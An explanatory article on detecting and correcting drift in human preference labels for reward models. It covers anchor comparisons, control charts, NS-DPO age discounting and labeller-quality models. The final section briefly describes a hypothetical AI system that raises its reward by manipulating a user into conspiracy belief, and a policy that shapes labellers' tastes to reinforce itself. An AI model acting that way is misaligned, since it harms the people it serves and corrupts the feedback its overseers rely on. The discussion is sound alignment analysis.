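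A flexible reward model can learn different standards from one pooled dataset if its input shows which standard applies. For example, it can learn to reward detail in answers about tax and brevity in small talk. It can't separate two versions of a guideline unless something in the text, such as an old model's writing style, shows which version applied.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that infers a new person's reward function from a few of that person's labelled comparisons. A developer could use a few comparisons from the current batch in the same way. The model would still learn from old labels what good answers have in common, and it would infer from the new ones how much each feature counts now. These comparisons would have to include pairs that differ in the features whose value has changed. The model can't detect a new rule about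 length if the two answers in every example pair are equally long.

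## How do campaigns check for drift?

To decide which old labels to keep, a developer has to know how much labellers' judgement has changed. It is best to measure this during the campaign, because labellers who have left can't judge the old pairs again. Stiennon and colleagues gave an early and unusually clear account of a check for drift, from OpenAI's work on training models to summarise Reddit posts.

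### OpenAI's anchor comparisons

The researchers called a gradual shift in labellers' criteria "labeler drift", and thought it might happen as new labellers joined and existing labellers gained experience. They expected it to lower agreement between labellers and researchers, or to make some policies more or less popular over time.

To detect drift, the researchers included the same kind of comparison in most batches. It paired a summary from the supervised baseline, a model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, with the reference summary written by the Reddit post's author. If labellers' preference between these two sources shifted over time, their judgement had probably changed. The researchers found that this preference "stayed relatively constant, within noise", but they don't give the rates.

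The anchors cost little extra because they also served as training data. The project also gave new labellers paid training on a shared set of comparisons, where they had to reach a minimum speed and level of agreement with the researchers. After that, 10–20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers with one another and show them where they had disagreed. The researchers sometimes did the comparisons themselves to measure how often each labeller agreed with them. They kept good labellers for the whole project and fired the weakest.

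Labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. On pairs of summaries from the baseline, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A developer who treats every disagreement as a labeller's mistake would therefore expect labellers to be more consistent than the researchers were with each other.

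The project's list of training data shows how many anchors it had at each stage. The counts below cover the small baseline only.

| Labels added for | All labels added | Anchors among them | Baseline in the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 10,790 | 5,404 | 750 million parameters |
| Second reward model | 31,124 | 12,779 | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Third reward model | 5,231 | 438 | New 1.3 billion version |
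| Fourth reward model | 17,564 | 1,335 | Another new 1.3 billion version |

Anchors fell from half of the new labels to about 8%, just as the policies were improving and a check was most useful. The baseline also changed at every stage. If a new baseline wrote better summaries while labellers became less tolerant of its typical faults, the two changes could cancel out and leave the rate flat. So a steady rate is good evidence of steady judgement only within a stage.

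### How small a shift can anchors detect?

A flat rate is reassuring only if there were enough anchors to reveal a shift. Suppose labellers prefer the reference summary with probability p₁ in one batch and p₂ in a later one. The number of anchors needed in each batch is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift. For a fall from 70% to 65%, this is

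n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370.

A fall to 60% takes only about 350 anchors per batch. Halving the size of the shift roughly quadruples the number of anchors.

By the same formula, if OpenAI's researchers had compared the first half of each stage's anchors with the second half, the smallest shift they could have reliably detected was about 2.5 points in the second stage, 12 or 13 points in the third and 7 or 8 points in the fourth. Comparing individual batches would have been less sensitive. The null result is therefore fairly strong evidence against drift in the second stage, which produced most of the anchors, but weak evidence against it in the later stages.

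Even a large set of anchors can't show whether it is safe to pool old and new labels. In the earlier example with 7,000 old labels and 3,000 new ones, pooling became harmful once labellers chose the longer answer about one percentage point less often. Detecting a drop in that rate from 62% to 61% would take about 37,000 anchors per batch, more than most campaigns could spare.

The formula also assumes that labels are independent. If 40 people supply the anchor labels, and two labels from the same person have a correlation of only 0.01, the number needed to detect a five-point fall rises from 1,370 to about 2,060. Most of this increase disappears if the same people work in both batches, because the lasting differences between them cancel out.

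Reusing the same anchor pairs in every batch also helps. Suppose labellers prefer the reference 95% of the time on half the pairs and 45% of the time on the other half, for an average of 70%. Drawing new pairs for each batch adds chance variation in how many come from the easier half. Reusing the same pairs removes that variation, so the developer needs about 30% fewer anchors, but labellers may remember pairs they have already seen.

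#### Why easy anchors miss changes on close pairs

OpenAI's anchors could also miss drift on close pairs. They compared a baseline summary with a reference, which according to Stiennon and colleagues was the easiest kind of comparison in the project. The hardest was between two summaries from the same RLHF policy. A shift in judgement could reverse many choices on these close pairs and hardly affect the anchors.

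Suppose labellers start to favour a confident tone, which adds 0.5 to the worse answer's score. On an easy pair with a gap of 3, the better answer's share of votes falls from 95% to 92%. On a close pair with a gap of 0.3, it falls from 57% to 45%, so the majority now prefers the worse answer. Detecting the change would take about 1,120 easy anchors per batch, or 250 close ones.

A developer would do better to use several kinds of anchor, including close pairs that differ in length, tone or another trait that labellers might come to value differently, and to track each kind separately. If labellers turn against long answers and towards confident ones, the two shifts may cancel out in an average over all the anchors.

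### What the other checks can and can't find

Anchors are only one source of evidence. The other common checks detect different problems:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer items | Inattention, or misreading a clear rule | Changes in taste, where no answer is correct |
| Hidden repeats | A person changing their mind between two dates | A misreading that stays the same |
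| Overlap between labellers | One person moving away from the group | A shift that the whole group shares |
| Expert review | Labellers moving away from the developer's standard | A shift that the experts share |
| Response times | Rushing, or letting a chatbot do the work | Careful work to a different standard |

Developers most often report overlap checks, as an agreement rate, but this rate can stay constant even when labellers' preferences reverse. Suppose every labeller has a 70% chance of choosing the longer answer in March. Two labellers then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If that chance falls to 30% by May, they still agree 58% of the time. Only a comparison across months would reveal the change, because a March labeller and a May labeller would agree just 42% of the time.

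Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same objection to quality control based on agreement, because they suspect that shared working conditions shift labellers together. Outsiders can rarely investigate this, because public preference datasets don't reliably identify the labeller and usually don't record breaks, workload or what the labeller had read beforehand.

Agreement can also fall simply because the pairs get harder, so a developer should compare it only on pairs of similar difficulty.

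Expert review can detect a shift that all labellers share, provided that the experts' judgments haven't shifted too. In OpenAI's project, researchers agreed with each other on 65–80% of pairs when they judged independently and on about 95% of those they had discussed, so discussion can evidently change people's choices. Labellers on the project also asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room, so the two groups' judgments could have shifted together. Campaigns can avoid this problem by having the experts record their choices before the campaign starts, as exam boards do.

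### Scripts that already have a mark

Exam boards in England check examiners with "seeds", students' answers that senior examiners have already marked. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), guidance from the exams regulator, explains that boards mix these answers into the real marking at random without telling the examiner. If an examiner's mark is very different from the agreed one, the board may pause them, retrain them and recheck their earlier marking. Rechecking earlier work matters in preference campaigns too, because a labeller who fails a check today may have been making the same mistake for weeks.

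*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) reports that seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's marking. In physics in 2015, examiners gave exactly the agreed mark to 94.7% of about 2.2 million seeds. They were too harsh on 59,683 and too lenient on 56,758, so there was almost no overall lean. Comparing these two counts can reveal a shared shift toward harshness or leniency that an accuracy figure would hide.

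Rhead and colleagues warn that a seed with perfect agreement may be useless for monitoring, since it could be a blank page that everyone marks correctly. Seeds that examiners often get wrong may be much better at exposing problems. A preference campaign has the same problem if it tests labellers with a choice between a sensible answer and gibberish. In the CIFAR-10H image-labelling data, the two workers whom Mou and colleagues chose as examples of gradual change both passed their attention checks.

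Preference questions often have no correct answer, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out in a review of quality checks. A developer can write a reliable answer key for pairs in which one answer invents a fact or breaks an explicit rule, but for most choices about tone or detail, the key would only record what the developer preferred that day. The key also goes out of date when the guidelines change. If a revision in May tells labellers to prefer shorter answers, those who follow it will start failing check items written in March.

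For long written answers, some exam boards instead use blind double marking, in which two examiners mark the same answer without seeing each other's marks. Some of these boards give the student the more senior examiner's mark. Others give the higher mark, unless the two are too far apart. Double marking doesn't require an agreed mark in advance, but it has the same weakness as overlap between labellers.

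#### How much disagreement should raise an alarm?

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a testing programme in the United States, also has current scorers rescore answers from earlier years. NCES, the government statistics centre that runs it, says agreement between the old and new scores should be within 8 percentage points of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year for questions worth two or three points, and within 10 for questions worth four to six. Comparing the two figures allows for how much scorers disagreed in the first place.

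Allowing agreement to fall by up to 8 points would be too loose a limit for close preference pairs. If labellers' chance of choosing the longer answer falls from 70% in March to 50% in May, March and May labels agree 50% of the time, compared with 58% for two March labellers. A 20-point shift in preference would therefore lower agreement by only 8 points, just reaching the limit. The rate at which labellers choose the longer answer is a much more sensitive measure, as long as the developer knows which features to look at.

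The testing programme NAEP also checks a larger share of answers when the sample is smaller. According to an archived NAEP page, a second scorer scores 5% of the answers in large state samples and 25% in smaller national samples. A preference campaign with small batches should also check a larger share of each batch, because precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share checked.

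### Repeats hidden in the queue

Unlike seeds, hidden repeats don't require a correct answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between and in a different session where possible. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item. Repeating 5% adds 500 ratings and raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

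They also say that 15–20 repeats per person are enough to estimate individual consistency. That is enough to spot someone who clicks at random, but not to detect much drift. For a labeller who repeats their choice 75% of the time, the standard error with 20 repeats is about 10 percentage points. With the 500 repeats in the example, the standard error for the whole group would be about 2 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed to check for drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies for annotator drift, but this general recommendation leaves open how many items to use and what result should cause concern. Chalkidis's survey of developers' documentation suggests that companies disclose little about how they collect feedback, so outsiders can't tell how many still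 use anchors like OpenAI's.

One recent dataset includes a full drift check, although it concerns annoying uses of "rather than" and contains no preference labels. Zamaraeva and colleagues hid repeated items in each batch and tested whether labels changed more often in one direction than the other. They used McNemar's test, which ignores items whose label stayed the same and checks whether the remaining changes are more one-sided than chance would explain. Neither annotator's changes leaned significantly in one direction (p = 1 and p = 0.5).

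One of them had moved only two labels into or out of "annoying", though, which is too few for the test to detect anything. Even if all the changes go the same way, it takes at least six to get a p-value below 0.05. A developer using this test needs enough repeats for a fair number of labels to change, so close pairs are again more useful than easy ones.

The researchers also protected their main comparisons by randomizing the order of the sentences. If an annotator becomes easier to annoy halfway through, the rate rises by about the same amount for every group, so the differences between groups stay roughly right. A preference campaign can randomize order within a batch but not across batches, because the newest policy's answers always come last.

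Repeats can also miss problems with how annotators interpret a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Each may give an item the same label every time they see it. If the whole team adopted one of these readings before the first repeat, the repeats would not reveal it.

### Control charts and change points

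A developer who tests every new batch against the first at the 5% level will eventually get a false alarm. With 13 later batches, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 49% if the tests were independent. Testing each batch separately also wastes information, because several small falls in a row can be convincing evidence of drift even if none is significant alone.

Factories solve both problems with a control chart called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Höhle (2010), in *Online Change-Point Detection in Categorical Time Series*, adapts it to yes-or-no outcomes and to paired comparisons. The chart keeps a running score C, which starts at zero and changes with each new label:

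C_s = max(0, C_(s−1) + log[P₁(label) / P₀(label)]).

P₀ is the probability of the label at the usual rate, and P₁ is its probability at the changed rate that the developer wants to detect. An alarm goes off when C rises above a threshold h. Because C can't fall below zero, months of normal labels don't delay the alarm when the rate changes.

Suppose labellers usually prefer the reference summary 70% of the time, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 60%. Each label for the reference then lowers the running score C by 0.15, and each label for the baseline raises it by 0.29. If the rate has fallen to 60%, C rises by about 2.3 per 100 anchors on average. With the alarm threshold h set at 5, the alarm would go off after roughly 200 anchors on average, while false alarms would occur about once in several thousand anchors.

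The chart requires the usual rate, which the developer has to estimate from early batches. If the true rate were 67.5% from the start, false alarms would be several times as frequent. The chart also detects only falls, so the developer needs another to detect rises. Höhle applied his methods to meat inspection at a Danish abattoir and, using the Bradley–Terry model, to detecting changes in the strength of six German football teams.

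A control chart runs during the campaign. Afterwards, a change-point method can search the whole record for the dates when preferences changed, which the developer can then compare with the dates of guideline revisions, new hires and model releases. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, developed one for the Bradley–Terry model. It divides the record into segments, fits separate scores to each, and chooses the division that minimises

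Σ L(segment) + γ × (number of segments),

where L measures how badly the best scores fit the labels in that segment. The penalty γ stops the method from adding a change point for every small fluctuation. A further step then adjusts each date to improve the fit around it.

In simulations with 100 items and two changes, 1,000 comparisons apart, the method found the right number of changes in all 100 trials. Its estimates of when the changes occurred were off by about 13 comparisons on average. But the simulated changes were drastic, such as a complete reversal of the ranking. Li and colleagues also tried the method on results for 24 basketball teams from 1980 to 2016. It found seven changes, including one in 1998, the year Michael Jordan retired.

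The method needs the same items to be compared before and after a change, as basketball teams are over decades, but most answers in a preference campaign get a single label. The number of comparisons it needs also grows roughly with the square of the number of items. A developer could treat each policy, rather than each answer, as an item. But old policies normally leave the queue as new ones arrive, so the developer would have to keep some there as anchors to link one period with the next.

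*Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (Han and Lee, 2024) extends the idea by splitting each item's score into a part that depends on known features and a part unique to the item. If the items are answers, the features could include length and tone, and the developer wants to find changes in their weights. The method still needs repeated comparisons of the same items. Dropping the unique part would remove that requirement, but then a change in a feature the developer left out could look like a change in judgement.

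Both methods also assume that preferences stay constant and then change abruptly, so they suit a revised guideline better than slow drift, which they would approximate with one or more artificial steps.

### Does dropping inconsistent labellers help?

Removing the labels of labellers whom a check has identified as unreliable can reverse majority verdicts. It did so for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, the set of harm ratings from 100 people that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed.

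The more consistent half of the raters gave a mean rating over 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and this gap was reported as the effect of filtering. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points if both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings.

At OpenAI, by contrast, Stiennon and colleagues report that their attempts to filter data "generally hurt reward model accuracy". For each labeller, they worked out how confident the person had to be for their choices to match the researchers' 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful than the rest, but removing them made the reward model worse. Excluding the labellers who agreed least with others didn't help either.

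These findings are compatible, partly because random errors average out. Suppose careful labellers choose the better answer 77% of the time and careless ones 65%, which is 27 and 15 points better than chance. The strength of the combined evidence is proportional to the average margin over chance times the square root of the number of labels. Adding 1,000 careless labels to 1,000 careful ones lowers the average margin to 21 points but doubles the number of labels, so the combined set is as good as 1,210 careful labels. Removing the careless labels would help only if careless labellers chose the better answer less than about 61% of the time.

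This argument fails if the less consistent labellers are also biased in one direction, as they were in PluriHarms, where they gave lower harm ratings. Collecting more labels from them would reduce the random error but leave the bias in place. A general tendency to give lower harm ratings can push a prompt below the 50-point cut-off for "harmful", but it cancels out when people compare two prompts.

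The two projects also measured success differently. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how the verdicts changed, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. OpenAI measured how well the reward model predicted labels. Removing annotators who share a bias with the people who supply the test labels can lower measured accuracy even when it brings the reward model closer to what the developer wants.

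There is also reason to doubt that the PluriHarms filter removed the right people. The verdicts came from simulated panels of five raters. Keeping only the more consistent half of the rater pool reversed 17 verdicts, but keeping only the less consistent half also reversed 11. Some verdicts would probably have changed with any smaller pool, and the researchers didn't test randomly chosen halves for comparison.

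The filter's measure of consistency is questionable too. It compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts, and it used no repeated items. Someone who gave 10 to a question about recognising self-harm and 95 to a request for methods would look less consistent than someone who gave both 90. Yet the first person may be making a careful distinction that they would repeat next month.

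Even a filter that checks whether labellers judge the same item the same way twice can remove the wrong people if the guidelines have changed. Labellers who follow a revised rule will contradict many of their old labels, so the filter would remove them and keep those who repeat their old labels because they never read the revision. Repeats can fairly identify unreliable labellers only if both judgements were made under the same version of the guidelines.

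## Can training allow for preferences that move over time?

A developer who finds that labellers' judgement has changed can still use the old labels. Training can use the date of each label, either to estimate how preferences moved or to give older labels less influence. Whether this helps depends on why judgement changed, since giving recent labels the most weight will do harm if they are the worst ones.

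### Scores with a date attached

The dynamic Bradley–Terry model gives every score a time index t:

P(y preferred to y′ at time t) = σ(r(x,y,t) − r(x,y′,t)).

Statisticians developed the dynamic Bradley-Terry model for sport, where teams improve and decline. According to *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023), Fahrmeir and Tutz first applied it to sports results in 1994, and it is also central to Glicko, a rating system that Glickman published in 1999.

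On its own the formula allows too much, since the scores could jump anywhere between one date and the next. Comparisons from a single period may also be too sparse to connect all the items, so *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (2021) pools neighbouring periods and assumes that outcomes change smoothly. A state-space model, the kind Fahrmeir and Tutz used, describes how the hidden scores move, commonly by a small random step each period. Each new batch then shifts the estimate a fraction K of the way towards that batch's own result. After many equal batches, K settles where

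K² / (1 − K) = q / V.

Here q is the variance of the random step, and V is the sampling variance of an estimate from one batch alone.

Suppose each batch has 500 close pairs that differ by one unit of length, and the weight on length typically moves by 0.02 per batch. Then V is 0.008 and K is 0.2, so a batch loses a fifth of its influence whenever a new one arrives. For a feature with a tenth as many labels, K is 0.07. Old labels should therefore lose influence more slowly for rare features than for common ones.

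A model in which preferences move in steps of a fixed typical size is a poor fit for guideline revisions. Glickman (2001), in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, warns that such models fail to allow for sudden changes. A developer who knows the date of a revision can allow one large step on that date and small steps otherwise.

Fitting a model to the whole history can also predict results better than giving old data less weight. Coulom's Whole-History Rating, which fits every player's changing strength to all their games at once, outperformed Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and a method that gave old games less weight. But a player on a game server may play hundreds of games, whereas most answers in a preference-collection campaign appear in only one comparison. The developer therefore can't track one answer's score over time, and has to estimate how the weights on features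 such as length change instead.

Unlike in sport, where the players change, an annotation campaign has to account for changes in the judges. Grand, Dittrich and Francis model this in *Markov models of dependence in longitudinal paired comparisons*. They repeatedly asked students to choose between four designs for a statistics course, and wrote each later score as the original score plus a change. Their model accounts for people's tendency to repeat their previous choice, and it can estimate separate scores for people who drop out. It requires the same people to judge the same pairs on several dates, which a campaign could arrange by repeating pairs across batches without telling the annotators.

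### How NS-DPO discounts old labels

Son and colleagues propose a simpler method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which estimates only present preferences without reconstructing how they changed.

It builds on ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. DPO reverses the earlier formula for how rewards turn an answer's starting probability π₀ into its new probability π, with λ again as the strength of the penalty. The reward that a policy implies is then

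r(x,y) = λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The constant cancels when two summaries are compared. Suppose λ is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the fuller beach summary and halved that of the shorter one. The implied gap is then log 4, or 1.39, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that labellers choose the fuller summary 80% of the time. DPO adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the labels.

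NS-DPO multiplies each label's loss by a weight that shrinks with age. For a label from time step t, with winner w and loser l, and with T as the present, the loss is

−γ^(T−t−1) log σ(λ log[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − λ log[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)]).

Labels from the latest step have a weight of 1, those from the step before have γ, then γ², and so on. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The same weights also work for training a separate reward model.

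Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's regret, which is how much reward the trained policy loses, by present standards, compared with the best possible policy. The proof assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, and that the starting model's answers vary enough to reveal every weight. It also requires a minimum and a maximum number of labels in each time step. Finally, the weights may move by a total of at most B, which the developer has to know. With d features and γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), the regret from n labels is at most of the order of

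d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4).

Without drift, standard limits shrink as n^(−1/2), so four times as many labels halve them. Here, halving the limit takes sixteen times as many. The result also guarantees little if judgement keeps drifting at a steady rate, because the total drift B then grows in proportion to n and the limit grows as n^(1/4).

### What discounting costs

If preferences haven't changed, discounting wastes labels. With a weight w for each batch, a set of equal batches is worth about

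(Σw)² / Σw²

batches at full weight. The table applies this to 14 weekly batches. The last column returns to the earlier example in which a developer reverses a rule about length after seven weeks, so that the true weight goes from +0.50 to −0.50. It shows what a single model would learn three weeks later.

| Discount per batch (γ) | Weight left on the oldest of 14 batches | What the 14 batches are worth | Learned weight on length |
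|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 100% | 14 | +0.20 |
| 0.95 | 51% | 13.4 | +0.14 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 8.2 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 3.0 | −0.37 |

A mild discount loses almost no data but leaves the policy writing longer answers. At 0.8, the preference for concise answers has the right sign but only a tenth of its proper size, and the discount loses the equivalent of nearly six batches of data. That loss applies to every feature, including those the new rule didn't affect.

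The right value of γ also depends on the length of a time step. Son and colleagues used 0.95 in several experiments with 100 steps, where the oldest labels kept only 0.6% of their weight. With the same γ in a campaign of 14 batches, the oldest batch would keep about half its weight. Reducing that to 0.6% would require a γ of about 0.68.

### Experiments on simulated drift

Nobody's judgement drifted in the NS-DPO experiments. Son and colleagues created the changes by switching between sources of labels whose preferences they already knew.

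The simplest test of NS-DPO used artificial data with 20 labels at each of 100 time steps. The true weights stayed constant for the first third of the time, changed gradually over the second, and then stayed at their new values. NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. The formula from the proof gives 0.94. A sliding window, which ignores labels older than a certain age, did about as well when it covered exactly the last third, but did worse when it included labels from the period of change.

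In the other tests, Son and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In one, the labels came from opinion surveys and shifted gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. In another, one reward model labelled the early pairs and a different one labelled the later pairs. NS-DPO's advantage over ordinary training reached as much as 20 percentage points when most labels had reversed and the switch came late. But when 70% or fewer of the labels had reversed, they report that NS-DPO only matched DPO. Meta's drop in accuracy could have been explained by a third of choices reversing, which is well below 70%.

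In tests that switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the researchers set γ with a formula that included the date of the switch. A developer who knew that date could instead stop using the earlier labels on the affected features.

NS-DPO also matched DPO when there was no drift. Discounting by 0.95 over 100 steps cuts the effective number of labels to about 39% of the actual number, so that test probably had more labels than it needed. Features that appear in only a few pairs may not have enough labels to be learned as well after discounting.

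More recent work still relies heavily on simulation. *PEARL* (2026) presents a method for cases where only some users change their preferences. In one test, it gradually inverted the rewards of 75% of simulated users over three rounds of training and then held them fixed. By the tenth round, the method led a simpler one by 3.6 points. The paper leaves out drift that continues indefinitely, on the grounds that real preferences settle. That may be true of one person's taste, but the preferences collected in a campaign that keeps revising its guidelines and replacing its labellers may never settle.

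*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) is designed for real people who score an AI agent's behaviour while it acts. Their standards shift over a session, so the method compares only scores given within about five seconds of each other and treats differences below 5% of the scale as ties. Changes in strictness then mostly cancel out. Campaigns that ask for paired comparisons already get that benefit, and the method wouldn't reconcile labels collected in March with labels collected in May that weigh response length differently.

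### Are the newest labels the best ones?

Discounting labels by age assumes that newer labels are better. This is reasonable after a guideline revision, at least for the traits the revision covers. It is doubtful that annotators' experience makes their later labels better, since the measured gains are small and uncertain.

The assumption is wrong for fatigue. If a time step is a whole batch, each step contains labels from both fresh and tired people, so discounting doesn't correct for tiredness. If the steps follow the order of labels within a session, the labels people gave when they were most tired get the most weight. Labels can also be less reliable at the end of a campaign. The Setswana-speaking students agreed much less in their last batch than in their first, yet exponential weighting would have given the last batch the most influence.

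In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how well models of people's choices hold up over time. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the facts shuffled. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

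The researchers trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on the later ones. For the 153 people who were below the median on both of the study's measures of stability, prediction errors became more common with each additional question since training in three of four tests. Constant randomness wouldn't produce that pattern, because it would make answers equally hard to predict at any date. Either a real change in values or growing tiredness would produce it.

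More stable participants also changed, coming to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been saving effort, in which case their early answers are the better guide. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should prefer the later answers. It wasn't possible to tell which from the choices alone. The researchers recommend reweighting for legitimate changes of mind, noise-resistant training for random ones, and asking people about their reasons.

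A developer could try several values of γ and keep the one that best predicts a test set. The best test set would probably be new judgements on a mixture of old and new pairs, made by rested, careful labellers who follow the current guidelines. If the developer tested on the newest labels instead, they would be assuming that those labels are right.

### Using the guideline version

When a guideline revision affects one trait, the developer can relabel only the old pairs that differ in that trait and keep the rest at full weight. This requires new labels, but it preserves evidence about rare prompts that would be weakened by discounting all the old pairs. Rule-based rewards avoid relabelling for rules that a grader can check.

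Another option is to tell the reward model which version of the guidelines each labeller followed. Adding a separate number to the score for each version would have no effect, because it would cancel out as a labeller's severity does. The version has to change the weights:

θ_v = θ + δ_v,

where θ holds the weights common to all versions and δ_v holds the changes under version v. A penalty on large values of δ_v lets the model keep what the versions have in common. After training, the developer scores all answers under the newest version.

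When Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt in their survey data, accuracy was hardly better than with ordinary DPO. However, there were 100 different steps, and the model had never seen the one used for testing. A guideline version would be an easier cue, since the same few versions would appear on thousands of labels.

The model still needs similar pairs labeled under both versions of the guidelines. If every pair labeled under the old version came from an old policy, the model may attribute the effects of that policy's style to the guidelines.

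### Allowing for careless or tired labellers

If labellers have become noisier while wanting the same things, the model needs to know how reliable each label is. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give each labeller k a quality η_k, the probability of agreeing with the true preference. For a score gap g between two answers,

P(labeller k chooses the first answer) = η_k σ(g) + (1 − η_k) σ(−g).

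When the labeller's quality, η, is 1, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. At 0.5 the labeller chooses at random, and their labels have no effect on the scores. At 0 they reliably pick the wrong answer, so the model reverses their choices. The researchers found that modelling quality this way improved rankings on real crowdsourced data.

Unlike the noise scale β, this parameter implies frequent mistakes even on easy pairs. A labeller with η = 0.8 and one with β = 0.57 both choose the better answer 64% of the time at a gap of 1, but at a gap of 5 the first chooses it only 80% of the time and the second 95%. So η better describes someone who sometimes clicks without reading, while a low β fits someone who reads everything but struggles with fine distinctions. Including a few easy pairs in each batch would help distinguish the two.

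A labeller's accuracy can also change over time. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) tracks each labeller's accuracy without an answer key. The method keeps many weighted guesses about a labeller's current accuracy, updates the weights as labels arrive, and uses the result to decide whom to ask next. It produced more accurate labels than a majority vote of all labellers.

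Preference campaigns usually collect only one label per pair, so a similar method would have to check labellers against the reward model's predictions. This is risky just after a new policy is introduced, because the reward model predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, and the method might count its mistakes against the people who labelled them.

### Linking one batch to the next

None of these models can distinguish a change in what labellers prefer from a change in how consistently they answer if the batches have nothing in common. In the earlier example of tired labellers, early pairs differed only in accuracy and late pairs only in tone. Labellers chose the answer with the better tone 62% of the time, which fits either a tone weight of 0.5 with the normal noise scale or a tone weight of 1 with twice the normal noise scale.

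Repeating some early pairs in the late batches resolves this. If tired labellers now choose the more accurate answer 62% of the time instead of 73%, and accuracy matters as much to them as before, the noise scale has halved. The developer can then correct the tone weight from 0.5 to 1. With 2,000 repeated pairs, the estimate of the noise scale would have a standard error of about 0.05, so the corrected weight would be uncertain by roughly 10%.

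Links also matter because, as Chen and colleagues explain, a Bradley–Terry fit with a separate score for each item can fail to have a best solution. If May answers win every comparison with March answers, raising all the May scores and lowering all the March scores always improves the fit. To prevent this, they add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. This keeps the scores finite, but the gap between March and May scores then depends partly on invented results.

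The methods need different records:

| Method | Records needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting by age | Date of each label | Weakens old labels that are still valid |
| Relabelling | Guideline versions and the original pairs | Costs new labels |
| Guideline version as an input | Version for each label, with similar pairs under each | May confuse a rule with a policy's style |
| Noise scale by person or period | Labeller identifiers or dates, with shared or similar pairs | May confuse noise with smaller score gaps |
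| Shared pairs | Old pairs judged again later | Covers only the kinds of pair repeated |

Outsiders often can't try these methods because public datasets lack the necessary data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that timestamps, at least, are often available, though Ghafouri and colleagues are more pessimistic. A company running its own annotation campaign could record all the necessary data cheaply.

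### Whose preferences should the policy serve?

Even with a perfect record of how judgement changed, the developer would still have to choose which period's preferences to use. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible ways to make this choice and find flaws in all of them.

In one of their examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content, which he never wants to see beforehand but always wants to see afterwards. If the system serves his initial preferences, it doesn't show him the content. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer records his preferences, the same rule makes the system keep him that way, even if he later has doubts. If the system serves whatever he wants at each moment, it scores highest by converting him, because it gets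 −100 points at one step and +100 at every later step.

Son and colleagues say that NS-DPO combines two of the eight answers. It treats present preferences as the ones that matter, and future users then get a policy that reflects past preferences.

A revised guideline poses less of a problem, since the developer has already decided what it wants. The choice is harder when the model may have caused the change in preferences. Labellers may come to like the newest policy's style through familiarity. Discounting older labels would then strengthen the reward for that style, and the next policy would show them more of it. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining a reward model may not break this kind of loop, because people may just express the preferences the system has shaped.

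A later judgement isn't necessarily more considered. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that quick comparisons miss what people learn after acting on an answer. A labeller who preferred confident travel advice in May knows no more about how the trip turned out than one who preferred cautious advice in March.

Carroll and colleagues propose, as one cautious option, accepting only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. In some cases this rules out everything except doing nothing. A developer could borrow the idea by giving full weight only to pairs that labellers judge the same way under the old and new standards. This would keep temporary shifts in taste out of the reward model, but it would also block deliberate improvements to the guidelines, so it suits only changes that nobody intended.
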